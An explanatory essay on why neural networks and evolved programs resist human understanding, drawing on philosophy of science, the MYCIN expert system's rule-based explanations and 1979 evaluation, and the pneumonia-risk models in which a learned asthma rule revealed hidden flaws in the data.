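# Why Deep Networks and Evolved Programs Are Hard for People to Understand

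## What makes a model opaque

A computer model is opaque when people can inspect every part of it and still cannot follow how it reaches its outputs. Opacity is common in two kinds of program that nobody writes line by line: neural networks and evolved programs. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, and a training procedure sets the strengths of the connections between them. Evolved programs come from a search modelled loosely on natural selection. Programs that people write as explicit rules are less prone to opacity but can still have it.

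Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. In a test with ten genuine applicants whom a separate human panel judged equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

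Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if an algorithm is a complicated neural network or the product of artificial evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it is sorting applicants by race. An auditor would have a better chance with a decision tree (a branching series of questions about the applicant) or a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them). The auditor might then discover that the model uses address information, which stands in for race, and that applicants who were born or once lived in very poor areas lose out.

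The bank is hypothetical, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the contrast two sentences and a reference to a statistics textbook. They do not explain what makes a network so hard to audit. Lack of access can't be the reason, since the bank has the model and could print every number in it.

### A network small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. They feed two units in a middle layer. Each unit multiplies every input by a number, the weight of that connection, adds up the results together with a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. The output then combines the two units:

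h1 = max(0, x + y)

h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

The weights into both units are all 1, the constant in h2 is −1, and the weights from the units to the output are 1 and −2. A unit's activation is its value for a given input.

| x | y | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

So the network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. It is also small enough for a person to see how it does this. Here h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 rises above zero only when both are. Subtracting twice h2 from h1 therefore gives 0 when both inputs are on.

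Tripling the weights into h1 turns it into max(0, 3x + 3y) and triples its activation. Dividing its outgoing weight by three cancels the change, so the network's output stays the same for every input. Any positive factor would work as well as three, so infinitely many sets of weights describe this one function. Someone who found a 3 on the connection from x to h1 and a 1 on the connection from x to h2 might wrongly conclude that x matters more to h1. A weight can be interpreted only together with the others. The order of the units is also arbitrary, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

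The answers don't reveal the method either. Suppose we replace the two units with max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), and let the output be their sum. This network compares the inputs instead of counting them, but it agrees with the first in all four rows of the table, so a developer who tested only those cases couldn't tell the two apart. They differ only on other inputs, such as x = y = 0.5, where the counting network gives 1 and the comparing network gives 0.

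None of this causes much trouble with six weights and a constant. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) points out that large networks are also transparent in a mathematical sense, because all their weights, perhaps billions of them, are open to inspection. But people can't interpret the resulting formula in terms of the thing it is about. Nobody can point to a unit in the bank's network and say that it stands for income, and one unit may well help represent several unrelated features of the input.

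### Training

A person chose the weights above. In practice a training procedure finds them. It starts from random weights, runs the network on an example with a known answer, and scores the error with a loss function, such as the square of the difference between the output and the right answer. For each weight it then calculates how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight the other way. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the rule for a single weight, which in words comes to this:

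new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here ε is the learning rate, a small number that researchers pick beforehand.

Suppose the weight from h2 to the output in the toy network is −1 when it should be −2. For the input (1, 1), the network gives 2 − 1 = 1. The right answer is 0, so the squared loss is 1. The slope for the faulty weight is twice the error times the activation of h2, or 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. With ε = 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.2, which is closer to −2. But the same step also changes the weight from h1, which was already correct. Its slope is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, so it drops from 1 to 0.6. If the weights into the middle layer stay fixed, the output for (1, 1) is now 0.6 × 2 − 1.2 × 1 = 0, as it should be, but the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) have fallen from the correct value of 1 to 0.6. Steps on later examples will have to raise them again.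 Training consists of many such steps and stops when the errors are small enough across the whole set.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, note that students in a first machine-learning class often have to write the learning procedure themselves. They place the opacity in the trained network. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, similarly distinguishes two algorithms in any machine-learning system, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system ends up with. Engineers write the first and can explain each line of it, while the second is a by-product of many small corrections made during training.

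### Evolved programs and written rules

A genetic algorithm searches without using slopes. For the same task, each candidate can be a string of four digits, its answers to the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The correct string is 0110. The search begins with a population of random strings. A fitness function scores each string, here by counting its correct answers, so 0111 and 1110 both score 3. Selection keeps the higher-scoring strings as parents. Crossover cuts two parents at the same place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. For example, 01 from 0111 and 10 from 1110 make 0110, which scores 4. The two leftover halves make 1111, which scores 2 and will probably not be selected. Mutation occasionally flips a random digit, which can introduce digits that neither parent had. The new strings then replace the old population, and the cycle repeats.

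In genetic programming, the candidates are programs or formulas. Creel describes the same cycle of competition, swapping and mutation, which rewrites the programs' code every round. The final program is often long and unintuitive, and its makers may know its class of algorithm but not the algorithm itself. A line of evolved code is there because it helped programs score well, or because it came along with other lines that did. No one put it there for a reason that a reader could work out. Evolved programs also tend to accumulate code that adds nothing to their fitness.

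In a rule-based system, by contrast, people write explicit if-then rules. A general-purpose program finds rules whose conditions match the current facts, applies them, adds their conclusions to the facts and repeats the process. For the toy task, two rules and a default are enough: if x is on and y is off, answer 1; if y is on and x is off, answer 1; otherwise, answer 0. Each rule can be understood on its own, and the list of rules the program applied can also serve as an explanation of the answer. However, somebody must know the rules beforehand, and for many tasks, such as recognising a face, nobody can state them.

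A program written by people can still be hard for people to understand. Creel gives the example of climate models, which teams of scientists assemble over years from sub-models of the oceans, ice, clouds and so on. To make the sub-models run together, programmers add local fixes with no theoretical motivation, and eventually the code no longer quite matches the algorithm described.

A very long program can still be transparent. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved by computer that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their program checked 1,834 cases and ran for over a month, and no mathematician can check the whole proof by hand. Duede and Davey nonetheless count the program as transparent. Appel and Haken knew what it was doing at every point, and could in principle have said which case it had reached and how far the check had gone, because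 it followed the steps they would have taken themselves with more patience. A neural network trained to classify maps as four-colourable or not might well have got all 1,834 right in a minute, but its makers could have said only which map it was working on, not how it was judging that map.

### Kinds of opacity

People who call a system a black box may mean different things. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy among those affected, and opacity that comes from how machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which they operate. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for missing training, but neither would help a mortgage applicant if the bank's own engineers can't explain the model's decision. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention COMPAS,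 a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a black box because its owner keeps it proprietary, although its documentation suggests that the model is simple enough to understand.

Doboszewski and Elder credit Anders Søgaard with the most useful way to divide the opacity that remains after full disclosure. Inference opacity means not being able to say why the finished model gives a particular output for a particular input, and training opacity means not being able to say why training produced these parameters from these data. The rejected applicant wants an explanation of the first kind. A bank that wants to keep its next model from doing the same thing needs to know which past loans led the model to treat addresses as it does, which is a question about training. A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. The toy network is clear at inference,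 but if someone had trained it on a million shuffled examples and thrown away the record, no one could say how it got its weights.

Older philosophical work on opacity dealt with computer simulations. Paul Humphreys called a process essentially epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person, because of the kind of creature they are, cannot know all of its epistemically relevant elements. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) quotes and discusses this definition. It makes opacity a relation between a process and someone trying to understand it, which seems right, because a network that baffles every human might not baffle a different sort of mind. The definition's weak spot is the word "relevant", because, as Stein and Raidl remark, writers on simulation are often vague about which steps count.

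Humphreys also wrote as though part of the problem were that computers work too fast for people to follow. Creel objects that even the simplest sum on a modern machine runs too fast to follow, yet anyone can check it afterwards from the code and the logs. Slowing down a large computation would not help much, because a person might need more than a lifetime to go through it.

Zachary Lipton's criterion, which Creel discusses next, includes that limit. A model passes if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. This takes under a minute for the toy network, but for a network with a billion weights, a single input would take nearly 32 years at one multiplication a second.

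Creel thinks Lipton's test is still too easy, or at least too narrow. A model might have one path that anyone can trace, such as the one that leads straight to an error message, while the rest is impenetrable. A person could also step through a calculation without understanding it, which seems the more serious problem. For example, a clerk could work through all four rows of the table above, get every figure right, and never notice that the network was testing for exactly one input.

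Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a system. Functional transparency, which later writers also call algorithmic, is knowing the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Any of them can be missing while the others are present. Cosmologists understood the function that two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were supposed to compute, but coding errors came to light only when a team compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of telescopes carried by balloons, and reading the program would not reveal that.

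Under this scheme, a deep network first lacks functional transparency. Researchers who have the weights and an image can in principle trace each unit's response through to the final classification, but they may still be unable to say why the classification was correct or how much any one unit contributed to it. Duede concludes that the network therefore lacks structural transparency too, since people can hardly say how the weights carry out an algorithm they haven't identified.

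Run transparency also matters for the mortgage case, though Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not discuss why. Creel describes risk scores in criminal sentencing that use a defendant's number of prior arrests. Where police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same conduct, the scores reflect that difference, but no one can detect this from the algorithm or the code without knowing how the data came about. The bank's auditor has the same problem even with a decision tree. The tree may openly include a question about former addresses, but the auditor has to know something about who lived where to recognize that the answers can stand in for race.

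### What full access to training leaves unexplained

It would be natural to think that a complete record of training would at least remove training opacity. Researchers can have the data, the code, the starting weights and every intermediate state, which is more than a biologist or a meteorologist ever gets. Stein and Raidl argue that this is not enough, and they compare training with complex systems in nature. (Their term is learning opacity, and it covers any failure to understand how the weights evolve, not only the question of how the data led to the final values.)

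Part of Stein and Raidl's case is that in some systems, small initial differences grow until they dominate the result. They illustrate this with a formula from population biology, in which each value x is followed by 4x(1 − x). Starting at 0.51 gives a tenth value of about 0.53, while starting at 0.52 gives about 0.996. Networks show a similar sensitivity to the method researchers use to draw the random starting weights. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which two methods that differed only in the parameters of one probability distribution led to test errors up to 12% apart. In another experiment they cite, a network learned with one method and failed to learn at all with the other. They concede that whether this counts as a large effect from a small cause depends on what one calls small.

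Feedback between weights also makes a model opaque. Each update to a weight depends on the current values of all the others and changes the conditions for their next update, as in the worked step where repairing one answer spoiled two. Researchers therefore have no tractable theory of how the weights of a realistic network will change. They run experiments and generalise from the results, though those generalisations can be wrong.

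A network's behavior also depends on its training data, including the order of the examples. Networks that saw easy shapes before hard ones ended up performing differently from networks that did not. Stein and Raidl also report an experiment by Koh and Liang, who altered a single training image too slightly for the eye to detect. The network trained on the altered set changed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl present this as an adversarial case, so an ordinary change of that size might not have the same effect. But it does mean that a person could look through an entire training set and miss what changed the network's predictions.

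Stein and Raidl infer that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, and that the only way to make models less opaque might be to build interpretable ones from the start. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people cannot foresee what training will produce, even when they can see everything that goes into it. They could still learn how the finished network works by taking it apart, even if how it came to be that way stayed obscure.

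### Judging a model from outside

Some philosophers doubt that opacity always needs fixing. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between two kinds of knot properties and trained a network to predict one from the other. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The mathematicians then measured which inputs mattered most to the predictions and used them to formulate a conjecture. A proof of such a conjecture can be checked without understanding the network, so the network's opacity does no harm. Doboszewski and Elder similarly argue that astronomers can rely on opaque methods to reconstruct images of black holes, as long as other methods independently check the results.

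The bank cannot check whether the model's rejections were correct, because it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

Kroll, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, goes further and denies that software is inscrutable. People build systems for a purpose and can always examine them through their design, goals, inputs, outputs and outcomes. On this view, systems become black boxes because of the power of those who run them. Much of this is right. The evidence of discrimination in the mortgage story comes entirely from outside the model, from approval rates and ten test applicants, and it would be enough to worry a court. An auditor could also resubmit a rejected application with only the address changed and see whether the answer changed, which works as well on a neural network as on a decision tree.

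An auditor can test whether a model responds to an applicant's former address, but only after thinking to check it. An application with thirty yes-or-no facts has over a billion possible versions, and the model may respond to a former address only in combination with, for example, a first name and a type of job. The auditor can read such combinations directly from a small decision tree and then test them, but has to guess which ones to test in a large network or an evolved program.

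## MYCIN, a rule-based program that could show its reasoning

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with serious infections. Researchers at Stanford began work on it in 1972. They built it for blood infections and later extended it to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A doctor typed answers to the program's questions about a patient, and the program printed a list of likely organisms and a recommended treatment. It often had to do this before the laboratory had identified the organism.

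The designers thought doctors would accept such a program only if it could explain its advice. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) contrasts MYCIN with the probability-based programs then common in medicine, which did not try to follow an expert's steps and so were hard for users to understand. MYCIN's designers instead collected if-then rules from specialists in infectious disease. The original version had 200 rules, and by 1978 MYCIN had almost 500.

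### Rules and certainty factors

*Details of the Consultation System*, by Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's designers, gives a typical rule in English. If an organism is gram-positive (it keeps the violet dye in a standard laboratory test), is round, and grows in chains, then there is evidence with a strength of 0.7 that it is a streptococcus. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 chosen by the expert who supplied the rule. A factor of 1 means a statement is definitely true, and −1 means it is false. A factor of 0 means there is no evidence, or the evidence for and against the statement balances.

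Facts about the patient had certainty factors too, since a doctor might be only fairly sure of an answer. To calculate a conclusion's factor, MYCIN multiplied the lowest factor among the rule's conditions by the rule's own factor. For example, one rule with a factor of 0.8 concluded that an organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*, if it was gram-negative (it loses the violet dye), rod-shaped and aerobic. If those conditions had factors of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the lowest was 0.6, so the conclusion's factor was 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If any condition had a factor of 0.2 or less, MYCIN treated it as false and didn't apply the rule.

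Often several rules supported the same conclusion. MYCIN combined two positive factors, a and b, like this:

combined factor = a + b(1 − a)

Suppose the streptococcus rule gives a certainty factor of 0.7 and another rule gives 0.4 for the same organism. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.3 below full certainty, and the second closes four tenths of that gap, so the combined factor is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same result, 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.82. The total can't exceed 1, however much uncertain evidence is added.

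This suited a program that people kept adding to, because they could write a new rule without adjusting the old ones. But the formula treats every rule as independent evidence, so if two rules rely on the same fact, that fact counts twice.

The meaning of the resulting numbers is also unclear. In a consultation printed in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, MYCIN gave a single organism a factor of 0.74 for being *E. coli* and 0.7 for being *Bacteroides*. These can't be probabilities, because an organism can't be both and the two numbers add up to more than 1. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the functions that combined them, and argued for a new definition. A doctor could therefore check every step of MYCIN's arithmetic and still not know how much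 confidence a factor of 0.74 justified.

### From a hypothesis to a question

MYCIN began each consultation with a goal rule and worked backwards from it. The rule was roughly that if some organism needs treatment, the program should list the drugs that might work and choose the best. To determine whether an organism needed treatment, MYCIN looked up the relevant rules. One of them, Rule 090, applied to organisms associated with significant disease. The program then had to determine whether the organism was significant, and it had five rules for that. Under Rule 038, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule could determine where a sample had come from, so MYCIN prompted the doctor for this information.

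The program asked for laboratory results straight away, because the doctor might already have them. For matters that called for judgment, such as whether an organism had merely contaminated the sample, it asked only if its rules could not give an answer. When one of a rule's conditions was false, the program dropped the rule without checking the remaining conditions, which could save the doctor several questions. It also stored every answer for other rules to use.

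MYCIN built its chain of rules from the answers about each patient rather than following a set order, so its questions could differ quite a lot between patients. But every question came from a rule that MYCIN was using to reach a goal.

### WHY and HOW

A doctor could type WHY instead of answering a question. In another consultation in Scott and colleagues' chapter, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. Then it gives the rest of the rule, which it has yet to check: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. The reply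 ends with the rule's number, 037.

The doctor types WHY again, and the program moves up one level. It needs the category to identify the organism, and it prints Rule 003, which links the two. By repeating WHY, a doctor could trace the reasoning up to the goal of the consultation.

HOW worked in the other direction, tracing a conclusion back to the rule or answer that supported it. When the doctor asked how the program had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027, which gave that conclusion a certainty factor of 0.8 and gave 0.2 to the alternative that the organism grew only without oxygen. When the doctor asked how it had established that the organism was gram-negative, the program replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

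After the consultation, the doctor could type questions in ordinary English. For example, a doctor who asked how MYCIN had identified an organism as *E. coli* got a list of three rules, with a running total of 0.47 after Rule 021, 0.55 after Rule 084 and 0.74 after Rule 003. Under the formula for combining factors, Rule 084 must have contributed about 0.15 and Rule 003 about 0.42, so Rule 003 mattered much more.

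Two features of the design made these answers possible. The programmers built all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English. MYCIN could therefore translate a new rule immediately, without anyone writing a separate explanation. MYCIN also kept what Scott and colleagues call a history tree. For each goal, it recorded whether MYCIN had asked the doctor or tried rules, which rules had succeeded, and why the others had failed. A doctor could therefore also ask why MYCIN had ruled something out.

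MYCIN explained a conclusion by printing the rules it had used to reach it. If one of those rules was wrong, a specialist could spot it. Unlike the weights and activations of a neural network, the terms in the rules, such as "sterile site", meant something to readers because a doctor had used them in stating the rule.

MYCIN's explanation routines could read its rules but not the code of the rule interpreter, the part of the program that decided which rule to try next. Programmers had instead written their own understanding of the interpreter into each routine, so an explanation of why MYCIN hadn't tried a certain rule was only as reliable as that understanding.

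### The 1979 evaluation

A program can explain bad advice as clearly as good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the quality of the program's prescriptions for meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. They included at least one case each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis, and at most three viral cases.

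MYCIN prescribed treatment for each patient from a written summary of the case. Five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student also prescribed from these summaries, with no time limit and any reference books they wanted. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist thought it was either equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

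| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
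| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN had the highest score, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, too small a difference over ten cases to show that it was better. The study supports the conclusion that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists at a leading hospital, and without overprescribing. Like MYCIN, the doctors who had treated the patients never missed a treatable organism, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

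The judges often disagreed with each other, which helps explain why the top score was only 65%. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone. The other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable.

MYCIN was readable without losing accuracy, at least on this task, partly because specialists could put much of what they knew about meningitis into rules. But the study didn't test the program's explanations, since the judges saw only its prescriptions. Yu and colleagues also left open whether practising doctors would accept the program.

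### What the rules left out

Clancey found the weaknesses of MYCIN's explanations when he tried to teach with them. He and his colleagues built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to take medical students through MYCIN's rules. They assumed that MYCIN's explanation facility would do most of the teaching, but it was of little use to students.

Part of the trouble was the order of the conditions. One rule suggests two bacteria, pneumococcus (0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2), if the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The order of these five conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked them one at a time and tried to establish any that were still unsettled. It therefore had to establish that the patient had meningitis, then that it was bacterial, before looking for particular bacteria.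 About 40 rules followed the same pattern, which amounted to a sensible plan of going from the general to the specific. No rule stated that plan, and MYCIN could not have explained it.

The condition about age was there to keep the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but nothing in the rule distinguished it from a condition that counted as medical evidence.

In other places, the order was arbitrary because MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal by number. In one consultation, it asked about the patient's history of neurosurgery, then crowded living conditions, then alcohol, only because the rules were numbered that way. A student who read the full trace could not have told which parts of the sequence came from medical reasoning and which from the numbering.

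Clancey later reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stated the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts. To do this, he needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules' conditions were for. MYCIN's finished rules did not show how their authors had arrived at them, so the program had something like training opacity, although nobody had trained it. NEOMYCIN did not remove the problem completely. The order of its strategy rules made the program compare alternatives at one level before going into detail, but nothing stated that preference.

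Individual rules could be hard to read as well. One of them interprets the level of protein in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, using a table of 18 certainty factors spread over five ranges. An expert summarized it for Clancey: a level below 40 suggests a virus, while a level above 100 suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. Clancey doubted that a physician new to MYCIN could safely change the table without first learning why it was correct. Even plain words could be misleading, as rule authors had come to use "significance" both for evidence of an infection and for a sample free of contamination. The program's advice could still be right, but anyone who later changed one of those rules had to guess which sense its author had meant.

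These problems get worse as a rule base grows. In the 1980s, Digital Equipment Corporation used a rule-based program called XCON, or R1, to check customers' computer orders for missing parts and work out how the components should fit together. XCON grew to thousands of rules, which Digital's staff had to keep changing as the company introduced new products. The program reasoned forwards from the order. When several rules matched at the same step, it picked one, partly by favouring rules with more specific conditions. A new rule for one model of disk drive could therefore stop an older, more general rule from firing, even though nobody had changed the older rule. Someone could understand a rule and still not know when it would apply. With 5,000 rules, about 12.5 million pairs might affect each other, and although most never will, a maintainer has to find out which ones do.

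Clancey also found that many rules did not include their own justification, a gap that a smaller and tidier rule base would still have had. Some rules are obvious, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant, but rules that depend on a chain of causes are hard to understand without a justification. For example, MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight, because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. The rule mentioned neither bones nor teeth, so a doctor who asked WHY could learn only that the program needed the child's age to apply the rule.

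Clancey points out that there is no natural place to stop when adding the reasons behind MYCIN's rules, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. He thought an explanation should stop at something the reader already accepts, and few people need to be told why blackened teeth are bad. For MYCIN's 40 rules on bacterial meningitis, he described a program that connected each rule to a stage in the course of an infection. Its explanation of the rule about alcoholism was that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the body's defences. This was a real improvement, but people had to supply the knowledge separately, and when Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they themselves followed, the physicians very often couldn't.

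Doctors most need to know the reason for a rule when they are considering an exception to it. Clancey notes that an infection might kill a child, whereas tetracycline won't, so a doctor who knows why the rule exists may decide to break it. MYCIN's trace would show that doctor which rule had excluded the drug, but the doctor would already have to know about the drug's effect on teeth.

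## Pneumonia risk: rules, a readable model and a network on the same patients

MYCIN's designers got their rules from specialists, but a program can also learn if-then rules from patient records. In the 1990s, researchers on a project based in Pittsburgh compared such rules with a neural network trained on the same patients. They wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which was cheaper than a hospital stay and usually more comfortable.

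Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. Clinical experts picked 46 findings that might matter, including age, breathing rate, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers used eight methods to build models from 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

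The network had 63 inputs, because 17 of the measurements went in twice, once as a number and once as a range. It had eight units in its middle layer and about 600 weights, which is tiny by present standards. Even so, Cooper and colleagues listed a weakness: people could not easily inspect a trained network to see what it had learned, or add medical knowledge to it.

The rule learner searched the records for conditions that were associated with survival or death. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5. When rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules for each prediction and chose the one with the larger total. If the totals tied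 or no rule applied, it predicted high risk.

Plain accuracy is a bad target for this task, since a model that calls everyone low-risk is right about 90% of the time. Ambrosino and colleagues therefore varied the penalty for calling a patient low-risk who then died. When this penalty was the same as the one for calling a survivor high-risk, the rules classified about 90% of the test patients correctly but gave a low-risk label to 422 of the 451 who died. When it was 30 times as large, overall accuracy fell to 45%, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients labelled low-risk died (1%), which is about the rate the project's clinicians thought acceptable.

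Cooper and colleagues used each of the eight models to select the roughly 30% of patients it rated safest. In every case, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died. The network was among the three models with the lowest error rates. Another was logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each finding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. But all eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers estimated that reliably ranking logistic regression against any one of the other models would have taken about 450,000 patients on average.

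### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's data sets the rule learner learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The 1995 and 1997 papers don't mention this rule. The story comes from later accounts by Caruana, who had worked on the project.

Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team asked its doctors about the rule, and after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so they usually admitted patients with asthma at once, often directly to intensive care. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble sooner and get help earlier. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than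 other pneumonia patients. This explanation was the doctors' judgment and was not tested separately, but it is hard to think of a better one.

So the rule described the records correctly, but it would have been dangerous to follow. The project needed to know what would happen to patients who were sent home, and everyone in the data had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues had explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The assumption fails for patients with asthma because their low risk is a result of the hospital care. Collecting ideal data would have meant sending severely ill people home at random, which would be unethical. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under the usual care would want the model to keep the asthma pattern.

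Caruana writes that he and his colleagues were "pretty sure" the network had learned the asthma pattern. They inferred this, since nobody had read the pattern out of the network. The network had trained on the same records with asthma among its inputs, and training rewards the use of anything that predicts the outcome. The logistic regression had also learned the pattern, as a negative weight on asthma.

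The team could have tested this by switching the asthma input on and off and seeing whether the predicted risk changed. They also knew of ways to repair the network, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients or without the asthma input. Caruana and colleagues say that the team still decided not to use the network on patients, because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive care, in which case the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending pregnant women home. The team used logistic regression instead, where they could correct the asthma problem by changing one weight.

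The worry seems to have been justified. About twenty years later, a more readable model trained on the same data showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for patients with a history of chest pain, and Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease. He suspects the same cause, that these patients get care earlier and get more of it. In the 1990s, reading the rules had revealed only one problem in the data. The team missed these other patterns, even though the rules were legible, because the rule learner had not produced any rules about them.

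### A model made of curves and tables

The later model was a generalized additive model with pairwise terms. It gives each finding its own curve, which shows how much any value of that finding raises or lowers the risk, and it adds a table for some pairs of findings. For a patient with findings x1, x2 and so on, the calculation is:

score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + f12(x1, x2) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

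Here b is a baseline, f1 and f2 are curves, and f12 is a table for a pair. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no tables.

A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of death. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 to the score, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else about the patient changes the score, it is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, and the probability of death is 30%. A patient under 50 with the same fever gets −0.27 for age instead, which makes the score −1.47 and the probability 19%. A reader can see that the whole difference between the two scores, about 0.62, comes from age.

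The training program builds the curves out of many small decision trees. It first fits the best model it can without pairs, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 findings by how much each reduces the remaining error. Caruana and colleagues kept ten pairs, so the model had 56 terms. One of these terms was the table for age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, the risk rises with age, but among those with cancer, it is highest for the youngest. The sum of an age curve and a cancer curve could not express that pattern.

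The asthma term is a graph with two values, and the value for patients with asthma is lower. A doctor who sees this can set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so setting one to zero doesn't change the model's average prediction. The network has no single term to correct, because the effect of asthma passes through all eight middle units and mixes there with the effects of the other inputs.

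Still, the editor has to decide how much risk asthma should add, which can't be estimated from the records because they contain no asthma patients who stayed at home. Asthma also affects the score through a second graph, since one of the 46 findings is the number of diseases a patient has from a list of ten that includes asthma. Caruana argues for keeping variables like asthma in the data, where people can see their effects and edit them, rather than removing them. One reason to agree with him is that a model retrained without asthma might recover some of the pattern from related findings such as wheezing.

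Some of the other curves have clear features that are hard to explain. The risk jumps a little at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they say the second jump may also be an artefact. The curve for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 because the people who compiled the records treated all values in that range as normal and entered zero instead. Risk also appears to fall after age 100, where there are few patients. In slides from 2022, Caruana fixes this by forcing the curve never to go down.

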